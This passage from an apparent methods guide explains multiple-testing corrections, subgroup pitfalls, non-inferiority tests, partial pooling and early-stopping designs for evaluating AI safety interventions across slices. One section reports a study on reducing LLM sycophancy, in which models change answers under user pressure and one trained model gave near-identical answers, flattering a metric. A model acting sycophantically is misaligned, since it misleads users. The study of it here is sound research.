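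The best-known warning about this comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks in 17,187 patients, which its investigators reported in *The Lancet* in 1988. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned to placebo tablets. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the investigators also divided the patients by astrological sign:

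| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 11.1% | 10.2% | +0.9 |
| All other signs | 9.0% | 12.1% | −3.1 |
| All patients | 9.4% | 11.8% | −2.4 |

When patients were divided by star sign, which nobody believes changes how aspirin works, aspirin appeared slightly but not significantly harmful to Geminis and Libras and highly effective for everyone else.

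A test for interaction would not have exposed the error. The two effects differ by about 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. If Gemini and Libra had been the only pair anyone considered, chance would produce a difference this large about 0.2% of the time. But 12 signs can be paired in 66 ways and divided into two groups in 2,047 ways, so it is not surprising that one comparison is this extreme. The calculation has to account for the comparisons the analysts could have picked as well as the one they reported.

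### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose a developer tests a safety intervention in eight slices and obtains the p-values 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030, 0.041, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true effect were zero. Without any correction, five slices pass at the 5% level. Three common corrections set stricter limits:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
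|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/8 = 0.00625 for each slice. The eight risks of a false positive then add up to at most 5%, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%. Only the slice with a p-value of 0.001 is significant at this level.

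Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8. If that passes, it compares the next smallest with 0.05/7, then the next with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.001 passes but 0.008 exceeds 0.05/7 (about 0.00714), so only one slice passes, as with Bonferroni. A second p-value of 0.007 would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni.

Holm's method keeps the same 5% guarantee with looser limits. Suppose $k$ of the $m$ slices truly have no effect. When the method reaches the first of these, it has passed at most $m-k$ others, so the limit is at most $\alpha/k$. The chance that any of the $k$ p-values falls below $\alpha/k$ is at most $k \times \alpha/k = \alpha$. Holm passes every slice that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity.

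The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. It compares the p-value at rank $i$ with a limit of $i \times 0.05/m$, finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and declares that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value positive. The largest such rank in the table is 3, because 0.012 is below 0.01875 and every later p-value exceeds its limit, so three slices pass. A slice can pass with a p-value above its own limit. If the fifth p-value had been 0.031, the first five slices would have passed, including the one at 0.030.

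The rough reasoning is that if the method declares $R$ slices positive, its limit was $R \times 0.05/m$. Even if none of the $m$ slices had an effect, about $R \times 0.05$ of their p-values would fall below that limit by chance, which is 5% of the $R$ declared. The guarantee is an average over many studies, so more than 5% of the positives in any one study may be false. It also requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence. A stricter version that holds under any dependence divides the limits in the table by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8, or about 2.7, and only one slice would pass.

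Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense when a developer is choosing slices for follow-up and can tolerate a few wasted investigations. Controlling the family-wise error rate is better when a single false positive could lead to a harmful deployment.

Both kinds of correction make real effects harder to find. An effect three times its standard error has an 85% chance of detection in a single test, but only 49% under Bonferroni with 20 slices. To reach an 80% chance of detection (80% power), a slice needs about 1.9 times as many items with the Bonferroni correction as without it.

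### Who decides what belongs in the family

These guarantees apply to a family of tests, but the mathematics doesn't determine which tests belong in it. Suppose a developer tests an ineffective intervention on 20 independent slices. If all 20 tests form one family, the chance of any false positive is at most 5%. If the developer splits them into four families of five and allows 5% in each, the chance rises to 19%. With 20 families of one, it is 64%, the same as with no correction.

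The researchers who decide which tests belong in the same family usually want a positive result, so it helps if they decide before seeing the data. A sensible rule is to group tests if any one of them could support the same claim. If a developer would announce that a prompt "reduces harm in some languages" after a success in any of six languages, the six tests belong together. A company that serves only Thai users, and chose the Thai slice in advance for that reason, needs only one test. The same Thai result could be good evidence for that company but weak evidence in an announcement that picked the best of six. Tests on slices left out of the report also belong in the family.

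Adding slices to a family always makes it harder for a given slice to pass under Bonferroni and never makes it easier under Holm, but it can make it easier under Benjamini-Hochberg. If the developer in the table added 16 slices where everyone already knew the intervention worked, all with p-values below 0.001, the slice at 0.041 would move to rank 21 of 24. Its limit would rise to 0.04375, and all five of the original low p-values would pass. An analyst could exploit this by adding slices where the intervention is expected to work.

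### A sycophancy study with 166 tests

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) correct for multiple testing across every result they report in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, which is rare in safety papers. They trained small language models to stop changing their answers to please users. For each question, the model gave 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how often respondents would say "true". Training rewarded accurate predictions and answers that were more common than the group had predicted, so it didn't require knowing which answers were correct.

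On 100 held-out true/false questions, the main model, SmolLM3-3B, changed its answer under user pressure 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also varied the reward, tried four other models and a benchmark of longer conversations, and compared their method with several alternatives. In total, they did 26 training runs and 166 significance tests.

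They applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all 166 comparisons as one family, arguing that the false discovery rate applies to the whole set a paper reports. Seventy-seven passed. The limit at rank 77 was 77 × 0.05/166 = 0.0232, and the largest p-value to pass was 0.0228. As a rough guide, up to about four of the 77 could be false, though the method can't identify which ones.

Bonferroni would have set the limit at 0.0003. By an ordinary comparison of two proportions, the fall from 23% to 4% has a p-value of about 0.00004 and would pass even that. The rise in accuracy has a p-value of about 0.004, so it passes under Benjamini-Hochberg but would fail under Bonferroni. (The researchers treated the two sets of answers as unpaired, which they consider the more conservative choice.)

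Treating all 166 tests as a single family is transparent, but the strong results in it make it easier for weaker ones to pass. Suppose the two smallest p-values among one model's seven results on longer conversations were both 0.020. They would pass in the family of 166, but in a family of just those seven tests, the limit for the second rank would be 0.014.

The correction also does not account for chance variation in training. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed, so the p-values reflect only variation from the choice of questions. One lucky run could produce several false positives together, because its results share a model and test items.

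All 166 tests also check only for improvement. In one run, the researchers removed the reward for accurate predictions. With an ordinary prompt, the resulting model changed its answers under pressure 24 points more often than before training, and its accuracy under pressure fell by 29 points. Both changes are far larger than chance would explain, but they count as not significant because they are in the wrong direction. With the prompt used in training, the same model changed its answers 24 points less often, and this result remained significant after the correction. Training had left the model giving the same answer to nearly every question, so it had little opportunity to change its answers. The paper marks this result with an asterisk, but it still counts as statistically significant.

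### Simulations of the corrections

Each correction's guarantee is a limit on errors, and the actual error rate may be well below it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured this in simulations for evalstats, a software package that analyses AI evaluations. The simulated tests compared every pair among 3 to 20 systems that had answered the same items, so a family contained between 3 and 190 comparisons. The table gives the rate of any false positive when no systems differed, and the power, which here means how often the best system differed significantly from every other one:

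| Correction | False positives, pass/fail scores | Power, pass/fail scores | False positives, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Holm had only about one percentage point more power than Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg had the most power, but its low false-positive rate here should be interpreted with care. When no systems differ, every positive is false, so controlling the false discovery rate also controls the family-wise error rate. Once some systems differ, the method no longer guarantees family-wise control for those that don't.

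With 15 pass/fail items, Bonferroni and Holm produced a false positive in only 0.2% of simulations, far below the permitted 5%. On samples this small, they are stricter than necessary and so miss more real differences. Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method for 30 or more items. It repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how large the biggest difference would be by chance, accounting for correlations between the comparisons. For smaller samples he recommends Shaffer's method, a refinement of Holm's that uses logical links between comparisons. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C.

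These recommendations apply only partly to slices. Resampling helps little when slices contain separate items, because their results are nearly independent, although it could help when slices contain translations of the same questions. Shaffer's method reduces to Holm's when testing whether an intervention works in each slice, because those tests lack the logical links it needs. Romano-Wolf can produce too many false positives when one outcome is rare, and Arawjo advises against it if any group has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. A slice of 400 items with an unsafe rate of 1% would have about four unsafe cases, so Holm is probably the safer default for most safety slices.

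Arawjo ran eight prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets to imitate a small test. In 43% of these draws, the prompt with the highest score was not the best one. After correction for the 28 pairwise comparisons, evalstats' recommended intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, but in 97% with 80. Even with the correction, at least one of the 28 intervals from the bootstrap, a popular resampling method, missed the true difference in about 90% of draws, because the bootstrap is unreliable on so few tickets.

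Corrections for multiple tests don't remove bias in the scoring either. Arawjo had six language models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. Three of the six differences between topics were significant after Holm's correction, but scores from trained human raters showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated one topic. When Arawjo used human ratings of 30 essays per topic to estimate and correct the models' errors, no difference remained significant. In a safety test, a model judge that is equally lenient towards both arms may have little effect on the comparison, but one that gives higher scores to the style of one arm's answers could produce a false effect in every slice.

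### Works somewhere, works on average, harms nowhere

Whether a correction for multiple testing is needed depends on the claim. The claim that an intervention works in at least one slice needs a correction such as Holm's, because each test is another chance of a false positive.

To claim that an intervention works on average, a developer needs only one test of the pooled effect, provided they chose the slice weights in advance. This test needs no correction for multiple testing, however many slices the average contains. The developer can also report the effect on each slice as a descriptive result.

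The claim "the intervention does no harm in any slice" requires every slice to pass its own test, and again needs no correction. If one slice does suffer harm, the developer makes the false claim only if that slice wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring other slices to pass too can only make the false claim less likely.

Requiring an intervention to pass on every slice reduces power. If each of ten independent slices has a 90% chance of passing when the intervention is harmless, all ten pass with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so a harmless intervention would fail almost two times in three. For all ten to have an 80% chance of passing together, each slice would need a 97.8% chance.

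The results of Mytsyk and colleagues for five models show how much the claims can differ. With the ordinary prompt, the rate of changed answers fell by 19.0 points for SmolLM3 and 9.2 for Phi-3, but rose by 0.7 for Llama 3.2, 2.0 for Qwen3 and 3.0 for Gemma 3. The method clearly works on at least one model. The average effect is −4.5 points, but only −0.9 without SmolLM3. Qwen3's rate rose from 10% to 12% on 100 questions, and the unpaired 95% interval for that change is about −7 to +11 points, so a substantial harmful increase remains possible.

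### Testing for the absence of harm

Finding "no significant harm" in any slice, as reports often do, is not evidence that an intervention is safe. A small enough slice will almost never show significant harm, so a developer could make an intervention look safer by testing fewer items. The earlier slice with an estimated effect of +1 point and a standard error of 2 showed no significant harm, but its interval reached +4.9.

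Correcting the tests for harm spares the developer some false alarms, but it makes the tests even more likely to miss real harm to users. With 20 slices, a Bonferroni correction requires an estimate more than three standard errors above zero. If the standard error is 2 points, the corrected test would miss a true harm of 6 points about half the time.

A proper test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest harm that would be negligible, and starts from the assumption that the true harm is at least that large. The slice passes only if the data rule this out:

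$$\Delta_k + 1.645 \times SE_k < \text{margin}$$

With a margin of 2 points, the slice above fails because 1 + 1.645 × 2 = 4.3, which exceeds the margin. This is a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test also rules out a large improvement, so the whole 90% interval must lie within the margin on both sides of zero. Gringras used the equivalence test for his critic and other configurations. For safety, the non-inferiority test is usually enough, because a large improvement is not a problem.

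Such tests need many items. Suppose an intervention has no effect in a slice and the two arms give different results on 6.5% of items, as in the first invented example. For a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, the standard error must be at most 2/(1.645 + 1.28) = 0.68 points, which takes about 1,400 items. The Swahili slice in that example had 200. For an 80% chance that ten such slices all pass, each would need about 2,200 items. If the intervention instead reduced the unsafe rate by 2 points, about 350 items would give the slice a 90% chance of passing, because the true effect would be twice as far from the margin.

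The choice of margin is a judgement about acceptable harm, so researchers should make it in the plan, not during the analysis. A fixed number of points may also suit some slices badly. A margin of 2 points could be strict for a slice with a baseline unsafe rate of 30%, but it would allow a baseline rate of 0.5% to rise fivefold, to 2.5%.

### Drawing slice estimates toward the average

The methods so far give each slice a verdict. Partial pooling instead changes the estimates, drawing each one toward the average of all slices, more strongly where data are few. Suppose the true effects vary between slices around a mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If both the true effects and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate for slice $k$ is

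$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_k^2}\,(\Delta_k - \mu)$$

Suppose a slice has an estimated effect of −15 points with a standard error of 6, the overall mean is −5, and the standard deviation between slices is 3. The estimate keeps 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 of its distance from the mean, so it moves to −5 + 0.2 × (−10) = −7. Its uncertainty falls from 6 points to 2.7. If a larger slice gave the same estimate with a standard error of 1.5, the fraction would be 0.8 and the estimate would move only to −13.

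The adjustment is large because an estimate of −15 is unremarkable here. If 20 slices all had a true effect of −5 and a standard error of 6, the most favourable estimate would average about −16. Partial pooling accounts for this without requiring a count of the tests, and it makes extreme estimates from small slices less misleading.

Analysts usually have to estimate $\mu$ and $\tau$ from the same data. If the estimates from 20 slices have a variance of 45 and sampling error accounts for 36 of it, the remaining 9 gives a $\tau$ of 3. With only four or five slices, this calculation is very unreliable. It may give a $\tau$ of zero, in which case every estimate moves all the way to the mean.

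The main objection to partial pooling is that it can hide a truly harmful slice. Suppose another slice has an estimated effect of +8, an apparent harm, with a standard error of 6. The benefits in other slices pull its adjusted estimate to −2.4, an apparent benefit. The adjusted figures would put the chance of harm above 2 points at only about 5%, although the slice's own estimate is four times that size.

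Defenders of the adjustment can reply that the unadjusted data don't establish harm either, because +8 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. If nothing distinguishes this slice from the others, noise exaggerates most estimates like it. The adjusted result still leaves a 19% chance that the intervention does some harm there, which is a good reason to collect more data. The adjustment shrinks as data accumulate. With a standard error of 1, an estimate of +8 would move only to +6.7.

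This reply depends on the slices being comparable. If a filter's training data contained no Thai, a developer has a reason to expect a different effect in Thai and shouldn't pull its estimate toward the average for languages the filter covers. The normal distribution may also understate how likely extreme slices are, and a distribution with heavier tails would pull real outliers less toward the average. A reasonable compromise is to estimate and rank effects with partial pooling, but to base any claim that a particular slice is unharmed on that slice's own data.

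### Slices found by searching the data

All of this assumes that someone can list the slices, but analysts often search the results for places where the intervention did unusually well or badly. If a benchmark labels items by five languages, eight harm types and four formats, there are 17 slices defined by one property, 92 by two and 160 by three. If the intervention did nothing, testing all 269 at the 5% level would give about 13 false positives on average. Cut-offs on a numerical property, such as prompt length, add many more slices.

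Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials*, attribute much of the scepticism about subgroup analysis to researchers who use exploratory methods to make confirmatory claims. They quote Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell, who compare this practice to a gambler writing "first past the post" on the betting slip instead of a horse's name, then collecting the winnings whichever horse wins.

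Searching many slices also exaggerates the effects found. Suppose an intervention has a true effect of −2 points in each of 20 slices, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The best-looking slice will show an effect of about −7.6 points on average, nearly four times the true value. Even without picking the best slice, an improvement must be at least 5.9 points to be significant at the 5% level, so every significant improvement in this example overstates the true effect.

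The standard remedy is to search one part of the data and confirm the result on another. If the developer tests just one slice on fresh items, the confirmation needs no correction for the search, and the estimate will average −2 again. The new items must be independent of the old ones. Paraphrasing or rerunning the original prompts would carry over much of the luck that made the slice stand out.

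Müller and colleagues point out that splitting the data reduces power, because fewer observations remain for confirmation, and that a failed confirmation leaves the researchers with no subgroup. Confirming on half of the items makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all of them. AI developers can often avoid this trade-off by searching the whole benchmark and then writing new items only for the slice they found. This is much harder when the slice consists of rare events from real use.

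Müller and colleagues also present methods that search and test on the same data. These methods start from a target response and look for the set of patients whose expected response is above it, whereas a conventional analysis might divide patients at a chosen level of a blood marker and compare the two groups' average responses. With at least 95% probability, everyone in the selected set has an expected response above the target. One question that motivated the work is which patients have a low enough risk of side effects to go without monitoring after a dose. A developer could similarly ask which requests are safe enough to skip an expensive second model that reviews answers.

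The stronger guarantee requires assumptions. One of their methods assumes a particular regression model, and the other assumes that the expected response only rises or only falls as each characteristic increases. For requests, that might mean the unsafe rate never falls as a difficulty score increases. They cite a proof that, for continuous characteristics, a method with no assumptions would usually have to select almost nobody. If an analyst's assumption is wrong, the chance that the selected set includes requests that miss the target may exceed the promised 5%, so testing fresh items from the selected set would still be a useful check.

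## Comparing several interventions and stopping early

A developer may want to compare a safety prompt, a filter and extra training with the same unmodified system. In a multi-arm design, these interventions share one baseline arm, and the developer tests all four arms on the same items. Comparing $K$ interventions with the baseline on $G$ slices requires $K \times G$ comparisons, so three interventions and four slices require 12.

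Sharing the baseline saves data. With four slices of 500 items each, three separate tests would need 12,000 answers, because each would run its own baseline. The shared design needs 4 arms × 4 slices × 500 items = 8,000. With more interventions, the saving approaches half. *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* (Grayling and Wason, 2019) reports a similar figure from medicine, where assessing a treatment in a multi-arm trial often costs about half as much as in a separate trial.

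The disadvantage is that all the estimated effects depend on the same baseline answers. If the baseline arm happens to give unusually many unsafe responses, all three interventions look better than they are. When the arms are equally noisy, the estimated effects of any two interventions have a correlation of 0.5. This holds whether the arms answer different items or the same ones, as long as every pair of arms agrees to the same extent.

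The correlation slightly lowers the chance of getting any false positives but makes them more likely to occur together. For three useless interventions tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 12.5%, compared with 14.3% for separate baselines. But if one useless intervention passes as an improvement, a second has about an 18% chance of passing too, rather than the 2.5% it would have with separate baselines. Two successes against one baseline are therefore weaker evidence than two against separate baselines.

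### Dunnett's test

Charles Dunnett published a correction for this design in 1955. Bonferroni's correction allows for any relation between the tests, whereas Dunnett's uses the known correlation. Let $Z_k$ be the effect of intervention $k$ divided by its standard error. The test finds the limit $c$ for which, if no intervention has any effect,

$$P(|Z_1| \le c,\ |Z_2| \le c,\ \ldots,\ |Z_K| \le c) = 0.95$$

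For three interventions and a large sample, $c$ is 2.35, so an intervention passes with a p-value below about 0.019, compared with 0.017 under Bonferroni. This looser limit reduces the number of items needed for 80% power by only about 3%, so most of the reduction in items in a multi-arm design comes from the shared baseline rather than the test. Dunnett's test helps more when a study tolerates more false positives. In Grayling and Wason's example, a trial of two treatments for a blood disorder with a permitted error rate of 15%, Dunnett's limit is 0.087 and Bonferroni's is 0.075.

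Statisticians disagree about whether multi-arm trials need correction for multiple tests. Grayling and Wason note that nobody would correct if the same treatments were tested in separate trials. This argument against correcting is fairly strong when the interventions are unrelated and a separate decision is made about each, but weak when a developer tries three wordings of one prompt and plans to announce whichever works.

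Extra baseline data make every comparison with the baseline more precise. If the arms used different items, the most precise design for $K$ interventions would give the baseline $\sqrt{K}$ times as many items as each intervention. With three interventions, this reduces the variance of each estimated effect by about 7% compared with an equal split of the same total number of answers. When all arms answer the same items, a developer can run the baseline several times on each item, but this reduces only the noise between runs.

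### Testing the pooled effect first

Adding the three pooled effects to the 12 slice effects makes 15 tests, and Bonferroni's correction would give each a limit of 0.33%. Ordered testing is less strict. The developer tests the pooled effect first and tests the slices only if the pooled effect passes.

To apply this to three interventions, the developer can give each one a third of the 5%, or 1.67%. The developer tests each intervention's pooled effect at 1.67% and, if it passes, uses Holm's method to test that intervention's four slices with the same 1.67% limit. If the pooled effect is zero, the developer can make a false claim only when the pooled test wrongly passes, which happens at most 1.67% of the time. If the pooled effect is real, only the slice claims can be false, and Holm's method limits the chance of any false slice claim to 1.67%. The chance of any false claim across the three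 interventions is therefore at most 5%. Testing the pooled effect at 1.67% instead of 0.33% requires about 27% fewer items for 80% power.

Testing the pooled effect first suits interventions that have roughly the same effect in every slice. The earlier filter, with effects of −12 points in slice A and +4 in slice B, has a pooled effect of zero when slice A has 25% of the weight. It would usually fail the first test, and the developer would then never test slice A, where it works very well. Tests for harm shouldn't wait for the pooled result, because harm in one slice matters whether or not the average improves.

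### Six language models on one evaluation

A study that compares every arm with every other arm has more comparisons than one that uses only a baseline. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired analysis to this case. His method splits every score into four parts. When model $m$ answers question $i$, it scores

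$$y_{mi} = \mu + a_m + q_i + e_{mi}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the model's effect, $q_i$ reflects how easy the question is, and $e_{mi}$ is the remaining noise. An initial test, known as an omnibus test, asks whether any of the models differ. It compares the variation between models with the noise left over after accounting for the questions. Only if it passes does the analyst compare pairs, with a correction for their number. With just two models, the omnibus test gives the same answer as Miller's paired test.

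Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests. Six independent tests at the 5% level would have a 26% chance of at least one false positive, but these tests aren't independent because each model appears in three pairs. Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, and uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of them. The rate was 4.2% with Bonferroni's correction and 5.2% for the omnibus test.

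He then compared six older open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The omnibus test found clear differences ($p$ = 0.0005). Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without a correction and three with either Bonferroni's or Holm's. One of those three narrowly missed significance in a second analysis that also modelled the subjects, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

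The number of planned comparisons can determine whether a result is significant. The most accurate model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, beat Qwen1.5-7B-Chat by 3.7 points with a p-value of 0.009, which is not significant in a family of 15 comparisons. Naming Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the baseline in advance would have left only five comparisons, and the same result would have passed at Bonferroni's limit of 0.01. Choosing it as the baseline after seeing that it scored highest would not justify the looser limit.

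Two features of the method limit its use for safety interventions. It requires the omnibus test to pass first, which adds no protection because Holm's correction already controls the family-wise error rate, and which can occasionally block a real finding. Its equation also treats subjects as a source of noise, with no term for an intervention that works better in one subject than in another. A developer who wants effects by slice would need to add an interaction between intervention and subject.

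### Looking at the results early

Researchers can also save data by taking interim looks, which means checking the results before a test is complete, and stopping if the answer is clear. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a paper on whether models can read price charts, notes that researchers routinely stop evaluations early because of budgets, interim results or a provider withdrawing its model.

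Cancer researchers were in a similar position in the 1970s. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, describes a survey in which 33 of 40 trials had analysed their results before the end, while 22 of the 38 that answered a further question had no rule for stopping. He calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments would find a significant difference at some point:

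| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Limit at each look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five looks at the data have a 14% chance of producing a false positive, lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes all the earlier data. The chance keeps growing with more looks and reaches 53% after 1,000. Someone who checked forever would eventually find a significant difference between identical treatments.

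The last column gives the Pocock limits, which are the same at every look. Pocock illustrated them with a lymphoma trial that had five analyses. At the last one, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would be significant in a single test but exceeds the limit of 0.0158 for five analyses. He called the result "interesting but inconclusive."

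O'Brien-Fleming limits are very strict at first and looser later. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of when to start dialysis, uses p-value limits of 0.0015, 0.0181 and 0.0437 for its three analyses. A p-value of 0.01 at the first look would stop a trial with Pocock limits but not this one, while a p-value of 0.03 at the end would be significant only in this one. The two extra looks raised the planned size only slightly, from 546 patients to 560.

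O'Brien-Fleming limits are probably better for claiming that a safety intervention works, because early estimates are noisy and a false claim could lead to a harmful deployment. Limits for detecting harm can be looser. The original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming methods both require a fixed number of looks. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes a more flexible version, in which researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% false-positive rate they may use by the time they have a given share of the data. They can then change when they look.

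Stopping a test because the intervention seems useless, known as stopping for futility, reduces false positives but makes developers more likely to discard interventions that work. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, uncorrected stopping for futility lowered the false-positive rate below 5% and power well below the intended 80%.

### Tests that allow a look at any time

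Always-valid tests let researchers check the results after every answer and stop whenever they like. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains them as a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the intervention has no effect. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the money does reach $20, the result is therefore significant at the 5% level, no matter how often the tester checked.

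In the first invented example, 45 disagreements between the arms favoured the safety prompt and 20 went against it. If the prompt did nothing, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. Suppose the tester decides in advance to bet 40% of the money on the prompt at each disagreement. The money is multiplied by 1.4 after a win and by 0.6 after a loss, and ends at

$$1.4^{45} \times 0.6^{20} \approx 138$$

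This is well above 20, so the result is significant. It corresponds to an error rate of 1/138, or 0.7%, whereas an ordinary one-sided test of the same data gives about 0.1%. The first figure is higher because this test allows stopping at any time. The result also depends on how much is bet each time, and betting 80% would have left less than one cent.

The bets are fair only if items arrive in random order. If the developer ran all the English requests first and the prompt helped only in English, the money could pass $20 even though the pooled effect was zero. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use simulations in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* to confirm that treating a fixed benchmark as a uniform stream of items can produce false winners when models have strengths on different items. Their own method bets on complete runs of the benchmark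 and weights each part by its share of the items.

Separate guarantees for every slice require more data than one guarantee for the pooled effect. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares an always-valid interval for the pooled effect with one assembled from separate guarantees for $J$ equally weighted slices. In a simplified case, the assembled interval is at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide, and reaching a conclusion about the pooled effect takes at least about $J$ times as much data. With four slices, that means at least twice the width and at least about four times the data. Hait recommends separate guarantees only if the study needs to report each slice or might change the weights later.

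### Dropping interventions partway through

A multi-arm multi-stage design starts by testing every intervention against a shared baseline, then drops any that fail a rule at an interim look. Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues (2020) stress in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* that researchers must plan both the looks and the possible changes before the trial begins.

In the example with three interventions, the developer could plan one look after 200 randomly chosen items in each slice, with two rules:

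- Futility: drop an intervention unless its pooled effect is an improvement of at least 1 point.
- Harm: drop an intervention if the unsafe rate in any slice is at least 4 points above the baseline.

The results at the interim look might be:

| | English | Swahili | Thai | Arabic | Pooled | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Drop for futility |
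| Filter | −5.0 | −4.5 | −3.5 | +5.0 | −2.0 | Drop for harm in Arabic |
| Extra training | −3.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 | Continue |

The filter would have passed if the developer had looked only at the pooled effect.

The developer can calculate each rule's error rates. If an intervention and the baseline disagree on 6.5% of items, as in the first invented example, the standard error at the interim look is 0.9 points for a pooled effect and 1.8 for a slice. The futility rule would drop a useless intervention about 85% of the time. It would wrongly drop one with a true effect of −3 points 1% of the time, and one with a true effect of −1.5 points about a quarter of the time. About 7% of the time, the harm rule would drop an intervention that had no effect in any slice. It would detect a true harm of 6 points in one slice about 90% of the time, but a harm of 4 points only slightly more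 than half the time.

After the interim look, only the baseline and the extra training answer the remaining 300 items in each slice. The total cost is

$$4 \times 4 \times 200 + 2 \times 4 \times 300 = 3{,}200 + 2{,}400 = 5{,}600$$

answers, which is 30% less than the 8,000 needed without dropping anything. If the developer had dropped only one intervention, the total would have been 6,800. If all three had failed, the test would have ended after 3,200.

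At the end, the extra training must still pass Dunnett's limit for three interventions, even though it is the only one left. It survived partly because it did well on the first 200 items per slice, and the final analysis includes those items. Its pooled effect of −2.1 points, divided by the standard error of 0.57, has a magnitude of 3.7, which would exceed the limit of 2.35. The two rules for dropping interventions need no further correction, because a dropped intervention can't be falsely declared a success. If the developer also wanted to declare success at the interim look, the plan would need stopping limits as well.

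### What early stopping loses

The developer learns less about whether an intervention is harmful when its test stops early. With 200 items, the 95% interval for the safety prompt in Arabic runs from −3.0 to +4.0 points. With 500 items and the same estimate, it would run from −1.7 to +2.7. The shorter test would not support a report that the prompt was "ineffective but harmless". This matters if someone later wants to combine the prompt with another intervention, or if another company already uses it.

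Stopping also distorts the estimates. Testing of the filter stopped because its result in Arabic looked bad, probably partly by chance. If the true harm were 2 points, the estimates high enough to trigger the harm rule would average about 4.7. The surviving intervention's benefit tends to look too large, because good luck in the first stage helps an intervention survive. The ordinary average doesn't correct these biases, but fresh items or special statistical methods can.

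A fairer comparison is with a fixed design that also uses 5,600 answers. Dividing them equally would give every arm 350 items per slice, with a standard error of about 1.4 points in each. The staged design gives a standard error of 1.1 points for the intervention it keeps and 1.8 for the other two, so it is better for choosing one intervention to deploy but worse for describing how all three behave.

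Much of the reason for stopping clinical trials early is that it is wrong to keep giving patients an inferior treatment, which doesn't apply to benchmark items. When a model can produce answers with little compute and another model judges them, it may be worth generating the extra 2,400 answers to measure harm in the dropped interventions properly. Stopping early makes more sense when each run takes an agent hours or experts have to grade the responses.

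### Use in AI evaluations

Very few AI evaluations have used these designs, and apparently no published test of safety interventions has used a full multi-arm multi-stage plan. The closest examples use only parts of such a plan. Fukui compared four doses of a safety instruction with a shared baseline in 16 languages, for 64 comparisons in all. The study ran in two stages, but the second stage added doses, and there was no rule for dropping any.

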